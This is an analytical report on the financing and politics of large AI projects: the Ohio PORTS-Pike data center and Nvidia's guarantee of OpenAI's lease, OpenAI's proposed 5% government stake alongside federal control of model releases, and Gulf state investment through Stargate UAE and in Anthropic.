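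Three cabinet secretaries went to Piketon in March 2026 to announce the new project, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026) that the government was "leveraging its assets—like our federal lands". In April, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) still described a data center "on leased land" at its own site.

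The plan then expanded onto private land. Forster (2026) reports in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* that a company applied to the state in May to build there. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a request for help with federal permits, puts the complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the government's site. OpenAI (2026) said in August that the project would use both. The government can write conditions into a lease on its own land but not on land SB Energy owns, so its leverage depends partly on how many buildings end up on federal land, which isn't clear.

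SB Energy still has to deal with federal agencies even though it is building on private land. On May 27 it applied for an Army Corps permit, which requires a federal environmental review, and the Fish and Wildlife Service is checking the effects on bats. SB Energy asked the federal Permitting Council to manage the process. The council coordinates reviews of large projects and can hold agencies to a schedule, but it can't issue the permit itself. *Trump alarms red state with power plant bombshell* (2026), a Raw Story article relaying Heatmap News, reports that by August the administration was rushing to finish its environmental review. The administration could presumably also let a review take longer.

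The campus needs separate approvals from Ohio. Salley (2026), in *Beyond the PORTS Fence*, describes applications to the state's environmental agency for six data center buildings and a large gas plant. State regulators also decide where power plants can be built.

### Gas plants funded by a trade deal

The campus needs much more power than the local grid can deliver. The March plan included 9.2 gigawatts of new gas generation, at a cost of $33.3 billion. The money would come from the $550 billion Japan promised to invest in the United States in a trade deal that lowered American tariffs on Japanese goods.

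SB Energy will not own these plants. It disclosed in its filing for an initial public offering (IPO) that another SoftBank affiliate is developing them, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of SB Energy's IPO filing* (2026). The US Department of Commerce and an arm of the Japan Bank for International Cooperation, a state-owned lender, would own the plants through a joint entity, according to Cape Fear Advisors. The federal government would therefore partly own OpenAI's power supply, although it is only a landlord and regulator for the data center.

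SB Energy's documents differ on how firm the funding for the gas plants is. In its permit request, the company wrote that the Department of Commerce had "awarded" the funding. It was more careful in its IPO filing, where a misleading claim could get it sued. There it wrote that the plants are "expected to be funded" from commitments that are "subject to political and budgetary processes", and that "no binding or non-binding agreement has been executed" between SB Energy and any government body on funding, building, owning or running them. The SoftBank affiliate may have its own agreement, but SB Energy is warning investors not to treat the $33.3 billion as settled. An assistant energy secretary was nonetheless promoting the investment in Cincinnati in October, as Steffen (2026) reports in *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio*.

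The transmission plan is more conventional. SB Energy is to spend $4.2 billion with the utility AEP Ohio on new and upgraded lines. OpenAI promises that SB Energy, not other customers, will pay the full cost of the upgrades the data center needs. The Department of Energy says SB Energy will make spare generating and transmission capacity available to the grid.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed a 20-year lease in August for about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity. It starts paying only as capacity becomes available. The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028 and would run largely on AEP's existing infrastructure. The remaining 90% needs new power plants and power lines, and would arrive in phases through 2032.

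These terms are generous to the tenant. If the gas plants never get built, OpenAI loses computing capacity it planned on, but it doesn't owe rent for buildings it can't use. The leases also give OpenAI termination rights and other remedies tied to construction milestones, while SB Energy can terminate if the credit support it needs isn't in place by the deadlines. OpenAI also has some money at stake as an investor in its landlord, SB Energy. It and SoftBank put in $1 billion earlier in 2026, according to Rooprai and Bautzer (2026) in *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*.

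SB Energy bears the construction risk, and it has never run a data center. It began in 2019 as a renewable energy developer, and in June 2026 its operating assets were about 2.2 gigawatts of solar farms and batteries. It had $138.7 million of revenue in the first half of 2026 and $439 billion of contracted future revenue, nearly all from data centers it hasn't finished.

A lender could see this project as risky because the landlord is inexperienced and the tenant, OpenAI, has no credit rating. OpenAI had asked the federal government for help with infrastructure financing the year before, but in Ohio its chip supplier provided the help.

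### Nvidia's stake and its guarantee

Nvidia paid $1.5 billion in advance for SB Energy shares, at a 10% discount to the eventual IPO price, and agreed to buy another $1.5 billion at the full price. The second purchase lapses if it hasn't closed by May 15, 2027. Nvidia can lose no more than the money it invests in shares.

The guarantee is much larger. In its quarterly securities filing, Nvidia (2026) reports guarantees with a combined cap of $105 billion, covering leases for the first 4.25 gigawatts. SB Energy will build this part of the campus in nine phases, and each guarantee generally starts when OpenAI's lease on that phase does. Nvidia expects the first to start in its 2029 fiscal year, which runs from about February 2028 to January 2029. The guaranteed amount rises as SB Energy completes more phases, then falls over each phase's 20-year lease. A guarantee ends early if OpenAI earns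 a satisfactory credit rating.

As of December 2026, Nvidia can't be required to pay anything, because no lease has begun. The $105 billion is a maximum, and Nvidia may never owe close to that much.

It is not entirely clear what the guarantee covers. Nvidia's first disclosure called the contracts "residual value guaranties", according to the newsletter The State of AI, and The Next Web titled its article *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*. But Nvidia's quarterly filing limits the guarantees to "defined portions of lease and power payments", and Nvidia's *Securing the Infrastructure of Intelligence* lists both those payments and a residual-value commitment. These descriptions would be consistent if the contracts based each building's guaranteed value on the remaining rent and power charges, but this is a guess, because Nvidia's note on the guarantees gives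 no formula.

News reports in July had put the guarantee at roughly $250 billion. In *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, Hong (2026) connects the smaller figure to worries that Nvidia is creating artificial demand for its own chips. Part of the reduction could be temporary, because Nvidia has an option to support another 3.8 gigawatts. At the signed guarantee's rate of about $25 billion per gigawatt, that would bring the total to about $199 billion. But Nvidia alone decides whether to use the option, and the report of $250 billion may have been based on quite different terms.

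In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of equipment for the first 4.25 gigawatts could bring it $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, and expects several generations over 20 years. It denies that the deal is circular financing, in which a supplier funds its customer's purchases, and says "OpenAI will pay the lease." This only partly answers the charge, because OpenAI plans to pay from revenue and from capital it raises from investors, and Nvidia is a major investor in both OpenAI and SB Energy, as SiliconANGLE notes. Some of the rent could therefore come from money Nvidia invested.

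### A hypothetical default

The guarantee is easiest to follow with simple numbers. Suppose SB Energy has finished a building and Nvidia guarantees its value at 100.

1. OpenAI becomes insolvent, or misses payments and doesn't make them up in the time allowed.
2. SB Energy looks for another tenant or a buyer. The best offer is worth 60.
3. Nvidia pays the difference of 40, so SB Energy and its lenders still receive 100.
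4. OpenAI now owes Nvidia 40, because it has agreed to repay whatever Nvidia pays out.

The last step may recover little, because a company that couldn't pay its rent probably can't pay Nvidia 40 either, and Nvidia would have to pursue it alongside other creditors. If Nvidia recovered a quarter of the debt, it would get 10 back and lose 30.

The price a new tenant would pay depends a lot on why OpenAI failed. If OpenAI lost its customers to Anthropic or Google, one of them might take the building at close to the full price, and Nvidia would pay little. If demand for AI had collapsed generally, a new tenant might pay only 20% of the full price, leaving Nvidia to pay the other 80% while its chip sales were also collapsing. Nvidia could afford a large shortfall today. A 40% shortfall on the full $105 billion would cost it $42 billion, and it earned $59.7 billion in the quarter that ended in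 July 2026. But it might earn far less if demand for AI collapsed, which is when the guarantee would matter most.

### Who bears the losses

| If this goes wrong | Who loses first | Why |
|---|---|---|
| SB Energy builds late or not at all | SB Energy's shareholders and lenders | OpenAI owes no rent yet, and Nvidia's guarantee hasn't started |
| OpenAI defaults on the first 4.25 gigawatts | Nvidia, within the terms and cap of its guarantee | SB Energy and its lenders bear whatever the guarantee leaves out |
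| OpenAI defaults on the other 3.75 gigawatts | SB Energy's shareholders and lenders | Nvidia has an option to support this part but no duty to |
| The chips lose value faster than planned | Whoever buys or finances the chips | Nvidia's guarantee is for land, power and buildings |
| The gas plants cost too much or lack customers | The entity that the US and Japan would jointly own | SB Energy doesn't expect to own or operate the plants |

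American taxpayers are not guaranteeing OpenAI's lease. SB Energy told the Permitting Council that it did not anticipate federal financing for the data center, and the largest known backstop comes from Nvidia. But the public still bears some risk, because if the gas plants go ahead as planned, the Department of Commerce will own part of a business whose main local customer is a single AI campus. The plants would connect to the grid and could sell power elsewhere, which limits that risk. Japan would supply the construction money, so the Japanese public has more to lose than the American public, at least at first. Part ownership could also make it harder for the federal government to refuse a rescue.

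In November, Pike County (2026) published a draft term sheet that would exempt each data center building from property tax for 15 years. SB Energy would instead make payments totaling $1.5 billion if it completed 17 buildings, or about $526 million if it stopped after five. Only $120 million is due whether or not any building operates. The $526 million would still be a lot of money for the county, and fewer buildings would put less strain on local services.

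The county has asked for public comments and has no final agreement with SB Energy. OpenAI and SB Energy have also promised a combined $80 million for local grants. OpenAI separately promised Ohio students up to $84 million in credits for Codex, its coding tool. The credits will probably cost the company much less than their face value.

### Progress as of December 2026

The project has a signed tenant and guarantor, but very little of it has been built. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two building sites and no foundations, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Abilene took about 29 months from the start of construction to reach roughly 800 megawatts. At that pace, PORTS-Pike would complete its first 800 megawatts in the spring of 2029, so SB Energy has to build faster than Crusoe did at Abilene to meet OpenAI's 2028 date.

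The power plants are further behind. In a November 19 amendment to its IPO filing, SB Energy described them as "not yet financed or constructed". An earlier version also listed them as not yet contracted, so there may have been some progress. Portsmouth Gas DevCo has applied to the state siting board for a 1.77-gigawatt plant, with hearings on December 10 and January 6. Its planned 5-gigawatt plant was still at the pre-application stage in mid-November, and a third appeared only in a filing with PJM, the regional grid operator. SB Energy doesn't explain how these three plants relate to the 9.2 gigawatts in the trade deal. The gas pipeline had no application on file as of November 12. AEP's main transmission line is further along, with a settlement in early November that is subject to conditions, including a study by PJM.

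The campus's financing is also uncertain. SB Energy reportedly hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion in its IPO, but the offering could slip to December or into next year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*. SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge in November to step back from reservations for power equipment. SB Energy says it can still get turbines in time.

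None of this is unusual for a project three months after the lease, but it leaves governments with many decisions still to make.

### The Commerce Secretary's discretion

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly had a say in which company would get the power, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Google reportedly approached him as well. His involvement is plausible because, under the trade deal, a committee he chairs recommends projects for the Japanese money, and the president selects them. Lutnick's department was also in line to own part of the plants, so he probably had a view on who used them.

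His discretion was probably greatest before August, while several companies wanted the power and none had signed a lease. The hope of winning several gigawatts could have made all four companies more careful in public, not just OpenAI. A change in all four during the months before the lease would be better evidence of this effect than a difference between OpenAI and its rivals, although many other things could cause such a change.

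The lease weakened this kind of leverage but didn't end it. Lutnick can't simply give OpenAI's contract to a competitor, but his department can still delay the funding for the gas plants. As a part owner, the department could also argue over the price of the power or who gets it first. Since 7.2 of the 8 gigawatts depend on new infrastructure, a long delay could leave OpenAI without most of the campus's capacity. Under its terms, OpenAI wouldn't pay for the missing capacity, and it could look for sites elsewhere, but replacing the computing power on short notice would be much harder.

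An administration would have reasons not to punish OpenAI by delaying the gas plants. The plants serve the entire campus, so a delay would be expensive and would also hurt SoftBank, Nvidia, AEP and thousands of construction workers in a state that voted for Trump. It would embarrass the officials who announced the project, and Japan might question what its money was for.

The interest from other developers makes the threat more credible, though, because officials could lose OpenAI and still keep the campus. If delays led OpenAI to give up its lease, SB Energy could offer the buildings to one of the companies that had wanted the power. Nvidia tells investors that another qualified tenant could take over the capacity.

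There is no public evidence that Lutnick or anyone else asked for concessions on AI safety or military use in exchange for the power. The Department of Energy's March announcement said the data center "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but it doesn't name OpenAI or commit it to providing that support. OpenAI thanked the Trump administration for its leadership when it signed the lease, but a developer building partly on federal land would be expected to say something like that.

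Trump's term ends in January 2029, when at most the first few phases will be open. The next president will oversee most of the construction and will inherit whatever share of the power plants the Department of Commerce then owns. If OpenAI is softening its positions to protect PORTS-Pike, it has to consider both Republicans and Democrats, who want different things from an AI company.

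## Loan guarantees and a government stake in OpenAI

In October 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for a tax credit on AI data centers. The following week, its finance chief suggested a federal loan guarantee, then withdrew the suggestion the same day. Nvidia guaranteed part of OpenAI's Ohio lease in 2026. By that summer, OpenAI was discussing a plan to give the government 5% of its shares, while the government was deciding when OpenAI could release its newest model.

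### The request for a tax credit

Companies that build chip factories in the United States can claim the Advanced Manufacturing Investment Credit, which Congress created to bring chip production back to the country. The credit is worth 35% of eligible costs, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). In a public letter to the White House science office, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked the administration to work with Congress to extend the credit to AI data centers, AI servers and grid equipment such as transformers.

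The tax credit would be worth $3.5 billion on a data center with $10 billion of eligible costs. A government guarantee would probably be worth less, about $2.5 billion over 15 years in the earlier $10 billion example. The tax credit would cost the Treasury the full $3.5 billion even if the tenant never missed a payment. It would go to the data center's owner, usually a project company or a partner such as Oracle, so OpenAI would benefit mainly through lower rent.

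Lehane also asked for "grants, cost-sharing agreements, loans, or loan guarantees" for manufacturers, to expand American production of goods such as copper, electrical steel and transformers, where China dominates supply or delivery takes years. He wrote that the government could start under existing law, using the Defense Production Act and the Department of Energy's loan office. OpenAI would benefit from faster transformer deliveries, but Lehane was not asking the government to guarantee OpenAI's own debts.

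### The "backstop" remark

On November 5, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said at a Wall Street Journal event that OpenAI was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps governments to help pay for chips. Asked what governments could do, she described "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen", according to the transcript in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI Sarah Friar sparks firestorm* (2025). She said it would lower the cost of borrowing and let a project take on more debt for each dollar of equity. She answered "Exactly" when the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment.

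Late that night Friar wrote on LinkedIn that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point" and that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI CFO Says Company Isn't Seeking Government Backstop, Clarifying Prior Comment*. The next day David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, ruled out a federal bailout for AI. Altman posted his own denial a few hours later, according to Tom's Hardware (2025).

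In a post that CIOL (2025) quotes, Altman wrote, "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI datacenters." He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. He suggested that governments could build and own computing capacity, as long as they also kept the profits. He also wrote that OpenAI "should fail" if it made a mistake it couldn't fix.

Altman's account fits Lehane's letter reasonably well, since Lehane had asked for guarantees only for manufacturers, but it doesn't fit Friar's answer, which was about financing the chips OpenAI uses. Altman's post also didn't withdraw the request for a data center tax credit. OpenAI was still asking for public money, and the credit might be worth more than the guarantee it had just said it didn't want.

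Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, pressed both sides about this. In a letter to Altman, Warren (2026) pointed out that he had rejected guarantees for OpenAI but not for the AI industry. She also quoted a March 2025 OpenAI letter that sought tax credits and loans for companies "building AI infrastructure". But some of her criticism went too far. In a November letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published, she wrote that OpenAI wanted Defense Production Act guarantees that could prop up its commercial data centers, whereas Lehane had proposed them for suppliers.

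Friar had retracted her remark the night before Sacks spoke, and the public reaction was bad enough to explain both her retraction and Altman's denial. The denial is therefore weak evidence that Altman was obeying Sacks.

### From a private pitch to a 5% offer

By then, Altman had already pitched the administration on a government stake in OpenAI. He first raised the idea in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*, which cites CNBC. The public did not hear about those conversations until June 2026.

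OpenAI published a version of the idea in April 2026, in a 13-page paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. It proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in the growth AI brings and pay them the returns. The paper also covered robot taxes and a four-day week, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). On its page for the paper, OpenAI called these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". A critic at Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy.

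The idea got much more attention in June, when Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies in a public fund. Altman then met Sanders privately, which Cappelletti and Kim (2026) describe as perhaps a surprising overture. On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and that this would make the public partners in the AI revolution. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar but still advised the White House, had warned that morning against nationalizing AI because he feared it would speed up an ongoing fusion of companies and government.

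The administration hadn't decided what to do with the shares. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put them in Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund, according to *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies* (Mueller, 2026).

In early July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, and that Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share. The shares would go into a fund like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so 5% would be worth about $42.6 billion.

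Divided among about 340 million Americans, the stake would be worth roughly $125 per person. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would get about $6 a year. Contributions from other developers or growth in OpenAI's value would raise the payment.

The gift would cost OpenAI's existing shareholders more than it would cost the company. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged total, an investor who owned 20% before would own 19% afterward. OpenAI would neither spend nor receive any cash, so the gift wouldn't pay for any data centers.

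### Anthropic's alternatives

No other large developer had agreed to contribute. According to Stocktwits' *Trump’s Government Wants A Piece Of Big AI?*, early reports of the talks in June said that Anthropic had not yet joined.

Anthropic had proposed similar policies. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders quotes its suggestion of "national sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI". Axios reports in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* that Anthropic supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts" in a more recent paper, with priority for people whose jobs AI might disrupt. These accounts would give people assets before AI changes the economy, rather than compensating them afterward through taxes and benefits.

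OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on the general aim of spreading ownership. The clearest difference is that Altman took a specific offer of OpenAI shares to Trump, Lutnick and Bessent while they were making decisions about his company.

### The Sanders bill and the Intel stake

Senator Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on June 18. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate their AI operations so that the public owned half of those. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, his office estimates that the fund would start at $7 trillion. A 5% yearly dividend would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person.

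If the fund took 5% of the same companies instead of 50%, it would start at $700 billion and pay each person about $100 a year. Most of the gap between OpenAI's $6 and Sanders's $1,000 therefore comes from how many companies contribute and what share each gives up.

Sanders also wants a seven-member commission to use the votes from the public's shares to block decisions it thinks would hurt Americans. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. In his op-ed, Sanders also called for the government to have equal representation on each company's board. Altman's proposal, as reported, includes no terms on voting rights or board seats.

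Sanders's office says the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses if the companies lost value. This is true in that the government would not have paid for the shares. But the fund would own half of each company, so its value would fall with theirs, and the dividends would probably shrink too.

The closest precedent for a voluntary stake is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the government took 9.9% of the company for $8.9 billion, converting grants under the CHIPS Act into shares at $20.47 each. Axios reported in July 2026 that Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% since, which would make the stake worth more than $40 billion. Chip stocks in general also rose a lot in that time, so government ownership may have had little to do with the gain. Still, Trump said he "should be a stockbroker", according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom*, and he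 will presumably want to repeat a profit like that.

Intel was getting public money that the government could convert into shares. OpenAI has no comparable grant, which is one reason to doubt that the administration could accept its shares without Congress. According to Axios, a deal would likely require an act of Congress, and the Financial Times reported that it might. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, wrote that no legal mechanism existed. Setting up a fund that pays yearly dividends to every citizen may be harder than accepting a gift of stock, because the fund needs rules about who manages it and who gets paid, and Congress usually decides how the government spends money.

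### Owning shares while controlling releases

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to submit their most advanced models for a 30-day government review before release. Submission was voluntary, but within weeks the administration was deciding which models the public could use.

In March, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The US government later ordered the company to suspend two newly released models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over national security concerns, Fortune reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the government used the first American export controls on an AI model instead of on hardware, and the two models were unavailable worldwide for much of June. Anthropic got them back on July 1 after intense negotiations, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026).

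In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI delayed the full launch. Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval. On July 9, as OpenAI moved ahead with a wider release, Altman said the company had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials. *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026) reports that he didn't say what the changes were.

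A government that owns part of OpenAI would lose money by holding back the company's models. Suppose officials find that a new model is dangerous, and that delaying it for six months would cut OpenAI's value by 10%. The public's 5% stake would lose about $4.3 billion. The loss would be small next to the federal budget, and a conscientious official would accept it, but a president who had promised voters that AI would make them rich might find the falling share price harder to accept.

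The conflict would be far larger under the Sanders bill. Sanders wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but his fund would give people a financial reason not to. If safety rules reduced the value of all the companies by 10%, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and each American's yearly payment would drop by about $100.

Ownership could also distort how officials treat OpenAI's competitors. If the government had owned shares in OpenAI but not Anthropic in June, its order against Anthropic's models would have helped a company it partly owned. Anthropic would have had good reason to suspect the government's motive, even if the security concerns were real. Altman's plan to include every leading developer would reduce this problem, because the government would gain less by favoring one of them. But the government would still have a reason to favor established developers over new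 competitors and to want the whole industry to grow. Axios notes that such an incentive fits Trump's existing light-touch policy on AI.

Officials could also use their control over releases to obtain shares. A developer that loses revenue every day its model stays off the market might give the government a 5% stake to get the model approved. The administration has linked approvals to payments before, when AMD and Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China in exchange for export licenses. There is no public evidence that anyone made GPT-5.6's release conditional on a stake, and Altman had proposed the stake more than a year earlier.

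Lutnick warned Altman about releasing the model, had a preferred plan for the government's shares, and reportedly had a say in who got the power at PORTS-Pike. OpenAI signed its Ohio lease in August, the month after the 5% proposal became public. A favor or grievance in one of these negotiations could easily affect the others without anyone mentioning it.

Supporters of public funds think good design can solve much of this. Ma (2026) argues in *AI needs its own sovereign fund* that a well-designed fund can avoid conflicts between regulation and ownership, citing examples from South Korea and Singapore. A Hoover Institution commentary agrees that the managers matter most, but says the hard part is keeping them independent, because politicians will always be tempted to interfere.

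Norway's oil fund, often taken as the model, owns shares in thousands of companies around the world, few of which Norway regulates. An American AI fund would instead hold shares in a handful of companies that all depend on federal decisions. The government could reduce this conflict of interest by giving the shares to independent managers, removing the shares' voting rights, and perhaps requiring the managers to sell and diversify over several years. These changes would make the fund a better investment but less useful for controlling AI, so Sanders would probably object.

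### Why OpenAI might offer its shares

OpenAI presents the fund as a way to share the gains from AI. A decent argument for using shares instead of taxes is that OpenAI loses money, so a tax on its profits would currently raise nothing, while its shareholders already benefit from the large rise in its value. OpenAI also published the idea in April, before the administration restricted any of its models, which supports its explanation.

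Critics reply that the government can tax AI companies if it wants money from them. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser, wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." Others suggest a levy on the text that models process, which would raise money even from unprofitable companies. A one-time gift is also limited, and a writer in The Fulcrum argues that the White House should insist on more than 5%.

A less generous explanation is that OpenAI wants insurance against its own failure. Warren suspected in November 2025 that the company was trying to "entangle itself" with the government so that the government would have to step in with public money. When news of the share talks came out, The Decoder made a similar point in *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*, comparing the situation to the 2008 bank rescues. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026)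 adds that OpenAI and Anthropic may also want protection from regulation and Chinese competition.

A 5% stake alone would give the government little financial reason to rescue OpenAI. At the company's March valuation, the government would lose at most $42.6 billion in a collapse, and only on paper, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. A rescue could cost several times as much, because OpenAI expects a cash shortfall of about $278 billion through 2030. Governments also rescue companies they don't own, as the United States did with its banks in 2008, because of the damage a collapse would do to everyone else. Ownership might matter more through politics. If millions of families had OpenAI shares in their children's accounts, they would press members of Congress to protect the company.

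A bid for the administration's favor best fits the timing. The Financial Times, quoted in Weiß (2026), wrote that OpenAI was seeking to "clear political obstacles" by giving the administration a financial interest. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move". OpenAI was also preparing to list its shares, and The Decoder notes that a close tie to the government could protect it against future regulation.

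Altman first pitched the idea in early 2025, when the administration wasn't controlling model releases, so the GPT-5.6 dispute can't have prompted it, although it may have made him keener to pursue it. OpenAI already wanted other things from Washington, including faster permits and more electricity. But asking every developer to give up 5% is an odd way to win special treatment. The aim may instead be to make sure rivals give up the same share for good relations with the government, while OpenAI gets the credit for proposing it.

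Altman's offer could also look small next to Sanders's tax, which at the March valuation would take about $426 billion of OpenAI's stock, ten times as much as Altman's plan. Altman made his first pitch long before Sanders announced a bill, but by June 2026 he had another reason to support a milder plan.

If OpenAI hoped for lenient treatment, it had not clearly received it by July. The White House restricted GPT-5.6 despite more than a year of talks about a stake. OpenAI fared somewhat better than Anthropic, since it had to delay a launch while Anthropic had to withdraw models that customers were already using. But the stake talks aren't needed to explain that difference, because Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon and officials may have judged its models to be more dangerous.

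### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The fund was only an idea when Zuckerman wrote about it in late August. By early December, neither OpenAI nor the administration had publicly announced an agreement, and basic terms were still missing, including whether the shares would carry voting rights and who would manage them.

A deal has probably become harder since the summer. Anthropic listed its shares in November, so giving the government 5% of the company would now come at the expense of public shareholders, who could object or sue. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. If the plan needs a new law, they will help write it, and some of them prefer Sanders's 50% with voting rights to a voluntary 5% that Trump negotiated. In June, Sacks worried about what a Democratic government might do with shares in AI companies, and OpenAI may now have the same worry about its own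 proposal.

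## Gulf state money: Stargate UAE and Anthropic's investors

At the end of 2026, two Gulf monarchies already owned parts of America's leading AI developers, while the United States was still only discussing a stake in OpenAI. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund MGX holds shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Qatar's sovereign fund, the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), has invested in Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Abu Dhabi, the richest of the seven monarchies that form the United Arab Emirates (UAE), is also the site of Stargate UAE, a data center that a local company is building for OpenAI.

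OpenAI sought Gulf partners early. Anthropic ruled out Saudi money in 2024, then decided in 2025 to seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained his reasons in a memo that was leaked. The memo is rare direct evidence of how an AI executive expected foreign state money to affect his company.

### Investor, landlord and customer

A state that owns shares in an AI developer profits when the developer grows, and it can decline to join the next funding round. If a company the state controls also builds the developer's data center, the state gains influence over the developer's rent, electricity supply and expansion. The state can also be a customer if its ministries and companies pay to use the developer's models.

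A developer with several financial ties to the same government has more to lose by refusing a request. Suppose a ministry pays a developer $50 million a year and asks it to relax a rule against mass surveillance. The developer could refuse and lose the contract, but refusing is harder if the same officials control a campus that supports $2 billion of its yearly revenue and are considering a $500 million investment.

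Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, oversees most of these ties in Abu Dhabi. He chairs both MGX and G42, an AI conglomerate that builds and runs data centers. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025), a statement on the president's website, also lists him as deputy ruler of Abu Dhabi and chairman of the Artificial Intelligence Council. Mubadala, another of Abu Dhabi's sovereign funds, launched MGX with G42 in 2024.

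MGX has reasons not to pressure any one developer. It owns shares in three competing developers, has raised close to $50 billion for a new AI fund, and is backing a campus in France with Mistral, so it needs companies to trust it as a partner. It also probably cares little about American safety laws. Abu Dhabi clearly wants advanced chips and access to the best models, so its money seems more likely to affect what developers say about chip exports or surveillance than what they say about a safety bill in California.

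### Microsoft's deal with G42

Microsoft had already shown how an American company could work with Sheikh Tahnoon's businesses. In April 2024 it invested $1.5 billion in one of them, G42, for a minority stake, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, which worried American officials. Before the deal, G42 agreed to remove Chinese hardware and said it had sold its Chinese investments. The two companies also signed a security agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, that covered, among other things, who could use the technology.

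G42 gave up Chinese suppliers and got American chips and cloud services in return. Its promises were fairly credible because it would need American approval for each later shipment of chips. The Biden administration supported the deal, partly to stop Chinese companies from becoming entrenched in the Gulf.

The UAE had plenty to offer in exchange. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, points to the country's abundant energy and rapid construction, which American developers struggle to find at home. In September 2024, MGX and Microsoft joined the investment firms BlackRock and Global Infrastructure Partners in a fund for data centers and their power supply. Abu Dhabi was now investing in American infrastructure as well as buying American technology, and the Trump administration later made such investment a condition of selling it chips.

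### The 2025 agreement and Stargate UAE

In its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule capping chip exports to most countries, including the UAE. The Trump administration scrapped it in May 2025, as Trump was touring the Gulf. His deals there could let the UAE and Saudi Arabia import over a million advanced chips, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

In Abu Dhabi, Trump and the UAE's president announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus that G42 would build. The UAE could reportedly import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there.

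OpenAI announced a week later that it would use 1 gigawatt of the campus. G42 is building Stargate UAE, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate it. Nvidia supplies the chips, and Cisco supplies the networking and security. SoftBank is also a partner. In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI said it expected the first 200 megawatts in 2026 and thanked Trump for making the agreement possible.

The Decoder's *OpenAI and G42 will build massive AI data center in Abu Dhabi* reports that G42 is funding the project. If so, OpenAI has avoided the problem it had in Ohio, where its landlord needed a guarantee from Nvidia to borrow. G42 has the backing of a ruling family, so it can probably wait longer for its money than a bank would. The drawback for OpenAI is that its landlord answers to the government that regulates the site.

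The UAE also promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States that are at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. At Cleary Gottlieb's lower estimate of $21 million per megawatt, matching Stargate UAE would cost at least $21 billion, and matching the full campus would cost at least $105 billion. OpenAI said some of the money would go into its American Stargate sites, in addition to MGX's share of the Stargate joint venture.

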